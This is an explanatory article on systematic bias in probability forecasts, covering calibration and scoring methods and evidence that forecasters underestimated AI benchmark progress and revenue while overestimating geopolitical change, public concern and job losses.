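# Systematic bias in forecasts of rapid AI progress and sudden social upheaval

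## What it means for forecasts to err in one direction

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that a person, group or computer program assigns to a possible event before anyone knows the outcome. Since 2011, researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of these forecasts, mostly in tournaments where participants answer the same questions, each with a set date, and receive a score once the answers are known. The score measures how far the forecasts missed. Researchers who study directional bias look more narrowly at whether the misses fall mainly on one side, so that anyone who knew of the tendency could have expected them.

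Recent evidence suggests that forecasts often err in one direction, but the direction depends on the subject. In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity gathered 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people picked for top accuracy in earlier tournaments). One question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Forecasts of world politics tend to err the other way, by overestimating change. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) analysed a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, with questions ranging from the Syrian civil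 war to bond yields. The status quo changed in about 19% of cases. Most groups of forecasters, except the superforecasters, had given change a higher probability than that.

### From single misses to a signed error

A single missed forecast is almost no evidence of bias. An event with a true probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 trials, so a forecaster who gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance could in principle have been right to do so. Bias in one direction shows only over many questions that have resolved, meaning that what actually happened has settled the answer. To resolve, a question needs a checkable condition and a deadline. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* that a question about AI reaching human-level capabilities can never resolve "No" without a deadline, because it could always happen later.

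Given enough resolved questions, the natural test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given 20% happen 20% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of 100 events, and 10 of them happen. The signed error, forecast minus frequency, is +10 percentage points, so the forecaster overstated the probability of these events. If 30 had happened, the signed error would have been −10 points. If the error is stable, forecasters can correct new forecasts for it, which is called recalibration.

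The usual measure of accuracy hides the sign. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. In the example, the 10 events that happened score 0.64 each and the other 90 score 0.04 each, so the mean is 0.10. A forecast of 10% throughout would have scored 0.09. The difference, 0.01, is the square of the ten-point error, so a forecaster who was ten points too low would receive the same penalty.

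Good calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, describe a city where it rains on half of all days and a forecaster there who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning, whatever the sky looks like. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless, because they only repeat the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases.

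Bias is error in a direction that one could in principle state in advance, while noise is scatter with no such direction. Satopää and colleagues illustrate the difference with forecasters who estimate the probability that a fair coin will land heads on both of two tosses. Without further information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 36%, and is biased upward by 11 points. Another forecaster mistakenly relies on a toss of an unrelated coin, answering 50% if it lands heads and 0% if it lands tails. These answers average 25%, so they are unbiased, although each is off by 25 points.

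Averaging many people's forecasts reduces random error but does little to correct a bias they share. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging of geopolitical forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. A crowd's forecast can therefore be the best one available and still be biased. Noise can matter more than bias, however. Satopää and colleagues estimate that in the four-year tournament, removing all noise would have cut the comparison groups' Brier score by roughly half, and removing all bias by roughly a quarter. A better score also does not show whether noise or bias has fallen. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a language model trained to forecast under different reward rules. One version owed more of its gain to reduced bias than any other did, while a different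 version gained most from better use of information.

When events are rare, noise alone can raise the average forecast, because probabilities cannot fall below zero and errors around a low figure have more room above it than below. Satopää and colleagues therefore measure bias and noise on an underlying scale without limits, then convert the result into probabilities. Applying this conversion to their estimates for untrained individuals, 30 days before resolution, gives an average forecast of change of about 38%, against a base rate of 19%. With the bias set to zero and the noise left in, the average would still be about 26%. Noise thus accounts for about 7 of the 19 points of signed error, and averaging the probabilities does not remove them.

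Overconfidence is a separate fault, in which forecasts are too close to 0% or 100%. Moore and colleagues examined 494,552 forecasts from three years of the same tournament and took the outcome each forecaster thought most likely. On average, forecasters gave that outcome a 65.4% chance, and it happened 63.3% of the time, so their confidence was nearly calibrated on average. This is consistent with the finding that they expected too much change, because overestimating change can make forecasters either underconfident or overconfident, and the two errors can cancel in an average. For example, if a kind of change happens 19% of the time, someone who gives it a 40% chance is underconfident in the status quo, while someone who gives it 80% is overconfident in change.

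Many technology forecasts are about a quantity rather than an event. The matching test for these is the share of outcomes that land above the median forecast, which is the value the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Without bias, the share should be about half. If 15 out of 20 outcomes land above the median, the forecasts were probably too low, since a fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses only about 2% of the time. The test ignores the size of the misses, and someone has to decide whether a higher or lower value counts as progress. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50; the Forecasting Research Institute gives the actual cost as $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the medians were 0.32 and 0.60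 million tonnes a year, and the outcome was 0.01. Hydrogen cost more than forecast and far less carbon dioxide was captured, so progress was slower than the forecasters expected in both cases. The same people had underestimated AI progress, so a general tendency to underestimate technical progress cannot explain their errors.

### Too much change, too much "yes", too fast

A forecaster can lean toward predicting change, answering "yes", or expecting events to happen quickly. The usual wording of questions makes these biases hard to tell apart. For example, one question in the geopolitical tournament was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by 31 December 2011. "Yes" meant change, and the question resolved "No". If the question were instead whether Serbia would still lack candidate status on that date, a forecaster who expects too much change would give too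 low a probability, while one who favours "yes" would give too high a probability.

Satopää and colleagues dealt with the problem by rescoring their questions so that "yes" always referred to change. This gives the bias a consistent meaning, but it cannot remove a tendency to answer "yes" to the original wording. If most of the original questions asked about change, the rescored results still mix that tendency with a tendency to predict change.

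Asking about both an event and its opposite separates a tendency to give low numbers from an expectation that little will happen. Pratt and colleagues asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, for the probability of 78 events and of their opposites. On average, the model gave 25% to the events and 60% to their opposites. The two should add up to 100% but came to about 86%, so the model tended to give low numbers whichever way the question was worded. Someone who saw only the first set of answers might have concluded that the model expected little to happen in the world. But subtracting each answer in the second set from 100% gives an average of 40% for the original events, well above the 33% that human traders gave them.

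When something is already changing, its status quo can mean either its current level or its current trend. A person forecasting a test score can repeat last year's score or last year's gain. The Forecasting Research Institute used both as benchmarks, with one simple algorithm that assumes no change and another that continues the current trend. Someone who expects the score to keep rising at half its former pace is predicting change by the first standard and a slowdown by the second. Forecasters can expect too many sudden breaks and too little steady growth. This may partly explain the contrast between forecasts of politics and forecasts of AI, since a coup breaks with the status quo, while a higher test score continues it in a field where scores rise every year.

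### What makes a direction hard to establish

The arithmetic of the signed error treats each question as independent evidence. In the earlier example of 100 events given 20%, if 20% is the right figure and the events are independent, the probability that 10 or fewer happen is less than 1%, so a count of 10 is good evidence of bias. But if the events come in ten bundles of ten, and all the events in a bundle happen or fail together, that probability is 38%, and the same count is only weak evidence of bias.

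The outcomes of forecasting questions about AI tend to be correlated. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score AI systems, and a better general-purpose model tends to raise scores for mathematics, general knowledge and reading at the same time. If scores on ten benchmarks all exceed their forecasts, forecasters may have missed only one development. Correlation is less of a problem for geopolitical questions, at least when the organisers mix their subjects. Across more than 1,200 pairs of events in each experimental condition, Satopää and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.12 between the forecasts of one event and those of another, and judged independence a fair approximation. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts and runs tournaments, gave some questions less weight in its contest for automated forecasters in the second quarter of 2025 to counteract correlated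 resolutions.

Most long-range forecasts have not resolved yet. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 have resolved, and the next group will resolve in 2030. In 2022 and 2023, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 2024). Older forecasts are even harder to use. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into historical long-range forecasting, notes that forecasts are often worded too imprecisely to score, and that the data needed to check them may be private, unreliable or missing.

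The questions that resolve first are also not a representative sample. "Will this happen by 2040?" can resolve "Yes" next week but "No" only in 2040. In the early years of a set of such questions, the resolved ones will therefore over-represent events that happened sooner than people expected. A forecast that underestimates AI progress can be proved wrong within three years, as the Olympiad forecast was, but one that overestimates what AI will do by 2040 can't be proved wrong until then.

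The research agency behind the geopolitical tournament wanted hard questions, and Moore and colleagues report that it considered events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance too easy. This excluded borders that were obviously not going to move and governments that were obviously going to survive the year. The 19% rate of change therefore applies to the tournament's questions and doesn't measure how often the world changes. Forecasters who lean toward change on close questions may or may not do so on easy ones.

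Most forecasting questions resolve "No". Metaculus puts the share at about 70% on its main feed and at 80% for yes-or-no questions in the 2025 contest. Pratt and colleagues took two samples from a prediction market inside Google, where employees use a play currency to trade on the likelihood of events. In these samples, 211 of 351 events and 223 of 341 resolved "No". Pratt and colleagues attribute this to wording, because a question has to be very specific to be settled, and the more specific the condition, the less likely it is to be met.

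A high share of questions resolving "No" does not prove that forecasters expected too much. If 80% of questions resolve "No" and the average forecast is 20%, the signed error is zero. But the imbalance lets forecasters score well without skill by giving low probabilities. In such a pool, a forecaster who answers 20% to every question without reading any of them gets a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), against 0.25 for one who answers 50%. PaLM 2 benefited from this imbalance when, with a plain prompt, it scored 0.122 and beat the human traders' 0.133. When Pratt and colleagues gave equal weight to events that happened and events that did not, the traders did better, scoring 0.175 to the model's 0.196. Habitually giving low probabilities hurts a forecaster's score on questions about whether AI will reach high test scores, in years when it often does.

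## Forecasts of AI test scores

The Olympiad forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Three of the 38 resolved questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Language models did better on all three than most participants expected. The superforecasters had put the probability of the scores that the models reached at 9.3% for MATH, 7.2% for MMLU and 20.1% for QuALITY, and the experts had put it at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Across these three questions and the Olympiad question, the average was 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts, according to the institute.

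The strength of this evidence depends on how correlated the four results are. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. If a single advance in AI would bring about all four, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. AI results tend to be correlated, so the implied chance is somewhere in between. The tournament is therefore fairly good evidence that the superforecasters' AI forecasts were too low, and weaker evidence that the experts' were.

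Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate technology, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

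Individual forecasters failed to beat either of the Institute's simple algorithms, the no-change rule and the trend rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. These comparisons pool questions on all subjects. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, since the scores rose. The pooled result doesn't show how a trend rule would have done on those benchmarks.

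### Benchmarks and other measures of progress

An earlier set of forecasts suggests that people underestimated benchmark scores in particular, not AI progress in every form. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with 111 questions about AI, 69 of which had clearly resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested the crowd's forecasts for bias by checking where each result fell in the crowd's predicted range. For example, a result fell at the 80th percentile if the crowd had given an 80% chance to a slower one. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster's percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100.

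Prieto found no evidence of bias when he pooled all the questions, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. When he split the questions by subject, he found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of new research papers. It had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

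Prieto doubts that all the non-benchmark questions measured AI progress. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and sometimes lack the graphics chips that AI relies on. The number of papers that appear over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The forecasts also weren't very informative. About 30% of them scored no better than a forecast that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely. When the crowd was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th, so its errors were often large.

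The direction of the error may also have changed over time. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. He found no bias in the 34 resolved questions from a separate series from late 2019 and early 2020. Most of the questions in the main tournament came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after it, so they provide little evidence about forecasts made since.

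In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, set up a forecasting contest. The professional forecasters he recruited predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The actual score was far above the range most of them thought plausible. Steinhardt made his own forecasts for 2023. The best MATH score that year, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, was at the 66th. Both are close to the middle, so his forecasts show no clear bias.

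*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated of those who took part, while superforecasters from Hypermind, a forecasting company, underestimated progress the most. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. This suggests that people who followed the research closely could avoid underestimating progress, but two years of forecasts on so few benchmarks aren't enough to establish that.

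### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger and more frequent survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For most quantities, each participant gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The participant sees a one-in-four chance that the result will be below the 25th percentile, and the same chance that it will be above the 75th.

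In the summer of 2025 the panel forecast scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The forecasts covered the three easier tiers, which run from advanced undergraduate problems to ones that need a specialist. Participants saw that the best score so far was 19%, set in April 2025. The median expert predicted 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave similar figures. The public expected lower scores, with medians of 27%, 38% and 50% for the same dates.

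The forecast for 2025 was too low, but not by an unusual amount. In December, OpenAI reported a score of 40.3% in *Introducing GPT-5.2*, just below the experts' typical 75th percentile of 41.3%. The longer-term forecasts were much further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the best score as 94% by September 2026. That is well above the experts' median for the end of 2030 and also above their typical 75th percentile of 93%. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by then.

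The panel also underestimated scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey conducted between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that score alone means the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

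Todd gives a higher figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't name the problem set. The platform changes its problems, so the two figures may not be comparable, and the difference between them isn't evidence of improvement. Both are far above the median forecast for 2026, but the size of the forecast error is uncertain. A reader of the Institute's post noted that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem accounts for almost seven percentage points.

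In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI time horizons, a measure with no upper limit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, estimates it for each leading model. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The year-end result isn't known yet, but the experts' median will be too low if the record rises by more than another 18 minutes by then.

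Forecasts for 2030 can already be proved too low but can't yet be proved too high, so forecasts for dates that have passed are a safer guide. The panel's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was about nine points too low, a much smaller miss than the comparison with the 2030 forecast suggests.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has also scored his own forecasts. Three of the five results were within his forecast ranges. His forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were much too low, even though he had expected more progress on both than most of the panel did.

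### A survey that was close

The best evidence against a general tendency to underestimate benchmark scores comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Around the end of 2024, it asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. It recruited the 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs FrontierMath, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table gives the forecasts for the five benchmarks.

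| Benchmark | Best score at time of survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

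Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was about seven points too high. Respondents could also give an interval they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, 86% to 87% of the intervals contained it, so these were slightly wider than they needed to be. The figure was 76.5% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench.

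The written explanations for the Cybench forecasts suggest two reasons for the miss. Some respondents thought the tasks sounded hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might draw attention to the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks. For SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, respondents argued that companies were working hard to raise their scores on it and that benchmark scores quickly approach the maximum once they begin to climb. The median forecast was 88%, slightly above the 87% of problems that at least one of the many models tested by Epoch AI had solved.

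These respondents followed AI more closely than most people and expected more from it. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in the field, mostly five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That belief doesn't seem to have made their forecasts more accurate. Those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

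FrontierMath allows a more direct comparison, because the AI Digest respondents and the expert panel both forecast the best score at the end of 2025. Their medians were 40% and 31%, and the result was just over 40%. The groups had seen different starting scores. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the reported record from 2% to about 24% in OpenAI's own tests. The panel saw 19%, from Epoch AI's tests. From those starting scores, the medians imply gains of 16 and 12 points, so the difference in starting scores accounts for about half of the gap between the medians. The panel also made its forecasts later, with only about half as much time left in which scores could rise.

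The accuracy of the AI Digest median was also partly luck. Epoch AI reports that the median of forecasts made before the o3 announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% above it. The median of all the forecasts was closer than either.

The accuracy of the AI Digest forecasts for 2025 probably owes more to the year than to the respondents. FrontierMath scores rose by about 16 points between o3 and the end of 2025, then by more than 50 points in the next nine months. Someone who had forecast 2025 correctly and expected the same gain in 2026 would have been far too low. The forecasts also looked only a year ahead, so an error about the pace of progress had little time to accumulate. Prieto's results count somewhat against this second point, since he found that the accuracy of the Metaculus forecasts did not depend on how far ahead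 they looked. The survey's next edition, announced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, will be a better test. If similar respondents are close again for 2026, their knowledge of the field will be a more likely explanation.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd attributes his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier rate, and to his habit of choosing a figure halfway between what the two trends implied. This was reasonable, but a forecaster who does it on every question will be too low on all of them if the fast trend continues and too high on all of them if progress slows. Many misses in the same direction can therefore come from a single uncertain judgement, and do not prove that the forecaster's method was biased.

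Many panelists expected progress to slow down. In written explanations collected by Murphy and colleagues, those with low FrontierMath forecasts often argued that the fastest gains were over. Some pointed to a shortage of good mathematical training data. Others doubted that language models could do mathematics that requires new concepts, or that AI companies would keep trying to improve on this benchmark. Panelists with high forecasts were more likely to cite progress on earlier benchmarks. One noted that the best score on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024.

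Another possible cause is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps multiplying by the same factor. People who make this error add a similar amount for each period instead of multiplying. For example, a time horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles every seven months reaches 24 hours after 28 months, or four doublings. Someone who instead adds the first seven months' gain of 1.5 hours four times expects only 7.5 hours.

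The panel's time-horizon forecasts allow a check for exponential growth bias, because participants also forecast when a model would first reach eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 in April, implies doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, while a straight line through the same two points reaches it about a year later, in 2028. Exponential growth bias could account for a delay until 2028, but not until 2030, so the experts must also have expected progress to slow down. For the public, steady doubling gives the end of 2027 and a straight line gives 2029, both far earlier than 2037. The check is only approximate, because the medians of two questions need not reflect the views of the same people.

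Test scores need a different treatment, since they can't rise above 100%. Todd's second reason for his errors was that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%, because both represent a doubling. Forecasters can allow for this, and for the upper limit, by converting a score *p*, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

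The fraction inside the brackets is the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. If the log-odds rise by the same amount every year, the odds grow by the same factor every year. The score then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

If a score rises from 10% to 20% in a year, its odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. With the same growth in odds each year, the score would reach about 36%, 56% and 74% over the next three years. A straight line through the first two scores gives 30%, 40% and 50%, which is 6, 16 and 24 points lower. A one-year forecast can therefore be nearly right even if the forecaster assumes the wrong curve.

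Near the top of the scale, a straight line gives forecasts that are too high. If a score rises from 80% to 90% in a year, the odds grow by a factor of 2.25. If they grow by the same factor the next year, the score reaches about 95%, while a straight line predicts 100%. Using log-odds instead of a straight line therefore raises some forecasts and lowers others.

It also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The best FrontierMath score was about 1% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025. The next table compares the expert panel's median forecasts with the results of extending that rise both ways.

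| Date | Median expert | Straight line | Constant log-odds rate | Best score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 34% | 77% | About 40% |
| September 2026 | No forecast | 50% | 98% | 94% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 77% | Over 99% | Not yet known |

At the end of 2025, the straight-line forecast was much closer to the actual score, and the log-odds forecast was 37 points too high. Nine months later, the log-odds forecast was nearly right, and the straight-line forecast was 44 points too low. Progress was therefore not steady on either scale. The log-odds rate was also unreliable from the start, because a score of 1% on a few hundred problems is only a few correct answers, and one or two more would have changed the rate considerably. These comparisons assume the scores come from equivalent problems and similar tests.

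The table also shows that extrapolating scores in a straight line can't fully explain the panel's error. The experts' median forecast was close to the straight line for the end of 2025 but 22 points below it for the end of 2027. The experts expected progress to slow down, but on FrontierMath it sped up.

### Whether the scores overstate ability

High scores may exaggerate what AI systems can do. Developers can train their models on similar problems, and sometimes the test questions end up in the training data. The forecasts would still be wrong, since participants had to predict the score, however developers achieved it. Anyone who expected companies to train for the test should have predicted a higher score. But if the gains came mostly from such training, the errors would be weak evidence of how well people forecast AI's actual abilities.

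FrontierMath allows a limited test of whether access to a benchmark's problems inflates scores, because OpenAI has access to only some of them. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, OpenAI could see 28 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld another 20. If access had inflated the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 withheld problems (50%). This is evidence against the model having memorised answers, but the samples are small, and the comparison can't detect the effect of training on similar problems.

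Companies' own tests can also give higher scores than independent ones. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's highest figure for the model was 18.7%. This had little effect on the comparison for the end of 2025, when OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 and Epoch AI's figure for the best score was 40.7%. A more basic weakness is that FrontierMath checks only the final answer. Epoch AI points out that a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument, without solving the problem as a mathematician would.

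Problems that are new to everyone are harder to train for. The Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems each year, and the 2022 superforecasters gave the actual result a lower probability there than on any other test they forecast. Problems that nobody has solved are an even stricter test. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds up, forecasters underestimated AI's ability in mathematics as well as its test scores.

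Success in mathematics doesn't show that AI has improved as quickly at other kinds of work. Mathematical problems often have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier to train a model on them. RE-Bench, a test of AI's ability to do AI research, also consists of well-defined tasks with quick feedback. Real research can involve millions of lines of code and many pieces of work at once, so Epoch AI cautions that a high score on RE-Bench does not mean that AI can automate AI research. Prieto similarly thought the Metaculus results were consistent with AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lagged.

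## Forecasts of AI's effects on work, markets and public life

Forecasts of AI's economic and social effects have been both too low and too high. AI Digest's respondents, who came close on several of the benchmark scores for 2025, underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Their median forecast for the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem was 2%, and Epoch AI puts the result at about 0.6%.

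### Revenue

Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, it is well above revenue for the whole year, so respondents who confused the two would have answered too low. Epoch AI doubts that many did. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. AI Digest had also supplied an annualised starting figure, and anyone who multiplied it by a growth rate would have reached the same answer under either reading.

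The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure that respondents saw. The same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, so the old figure explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion miss. The rest came from revenue growing close to fivefold rather than 3.4-fold.

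Other forecasters made a similar error. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, predicted $17 billion. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she must have multiplied AI Digest's starting figure by a growth factor that seemed reasonable. Seven people who answered Metaculus's *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024) had a median of $15.7 billion, and nine who answered a Harvard student group's copy of the question (2025) had a median of $18.2 billion. The actual total was above the 75th percentile of both groups' forecasts. However, the groups were tiny and may have worked from the same starting figure.

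The forecasts for 2026 have also been too low. Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd reports that the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. People in the industry at the Cerebral Valley AI conference also guessed too low. Their median forecast for OpenAI alone was $30 billion, according to The Verge. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI had passed $40 billion by August.

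Estimates of the combined total vary. You and Bye put it at $105 billion in August, while Axios (2026) had reported about $120 billion in late July. The two companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently, with OpenAI including only the share it receives and Anthropic including the full price. Neither the gap between estimates nor the accounting difference is large enough to make a forecast of $90 billion for December accurate.

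Most of these forecasters expected growth to slow, which was reasonable because, as You and Bye note, technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. But OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew by a factor of 3.5 in the first eight months of 2026. Even extending the trend could produce too low a forecast. Epoch AI had estimated that if Anthropic kept growing sevenfold a year, it would overtake OpenAI in December 2026, but by the end of July Anthropic was reportedly at $65 billion and well ahead.

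Commercial market researchers have also had to raise their forecasts. Omdia, which forecasts technology markets twice a year, has made its largest upward revision since the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI software revenue set to exceed $200bn in 2026* (2026). It still expects growth to slow to an average of 30% a year between 2025 and 2031.

AI companies' own projections have a mixed record. In 2025 Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that figures that might have sounded crazy six months earlier no longer did, because Anthropic was on course to pass its base case easily. OpenAI's advertising revenue, however, is running below its projection. The Information reported that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and projected $2.4 billion in revenue from them that year. By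 the end of August they were bringing in $1 billion a year. The median forecast in FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue be as of December 31, 2026* is $1.8 billion, which would fall short of the projection even if that rate had applied all year. OpenAI had no sales data for advertising, although it had years of data for subscriptions.

### Public concern and jobs

When AI Digest's respondents made their forecasts, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or technology as the most important problem. The median forecast of 2% implied that this share would grow to four or five times its size, but it grew by about half. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a small round number, which matters when the share is this small, since 1% would have been a much better answer than 2%. The few who forecast more than 5% mostly expected job losses and safety fears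 to capture public attention.

The polling question is a narrow measure of concern because it counts only people who put technology ahead of every other problem. Someone who is very worried about AI but answers "inflation" is not counted. Cotra, whose forecast was also too high, would rather track where AI ranks among people's concerns, but she knows of no regular poll that does this. For December 2026 she again expects 2%, with a one-in-five chance of 7% or more.

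Employers have overestimated job cuts. In the summer of 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey of businesses expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the next year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction and two-thirds reported little or no change, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). Yet 39% of the 2026 respondents expect a reduction in the coming year. If they overestimate in the same proportion, about 17% will report one. This estimate is crude because it relies on a single year's error. The percentages are also shares of respondents, not jobs, so a company that cut five posts counts the same as one that cut five thousand.

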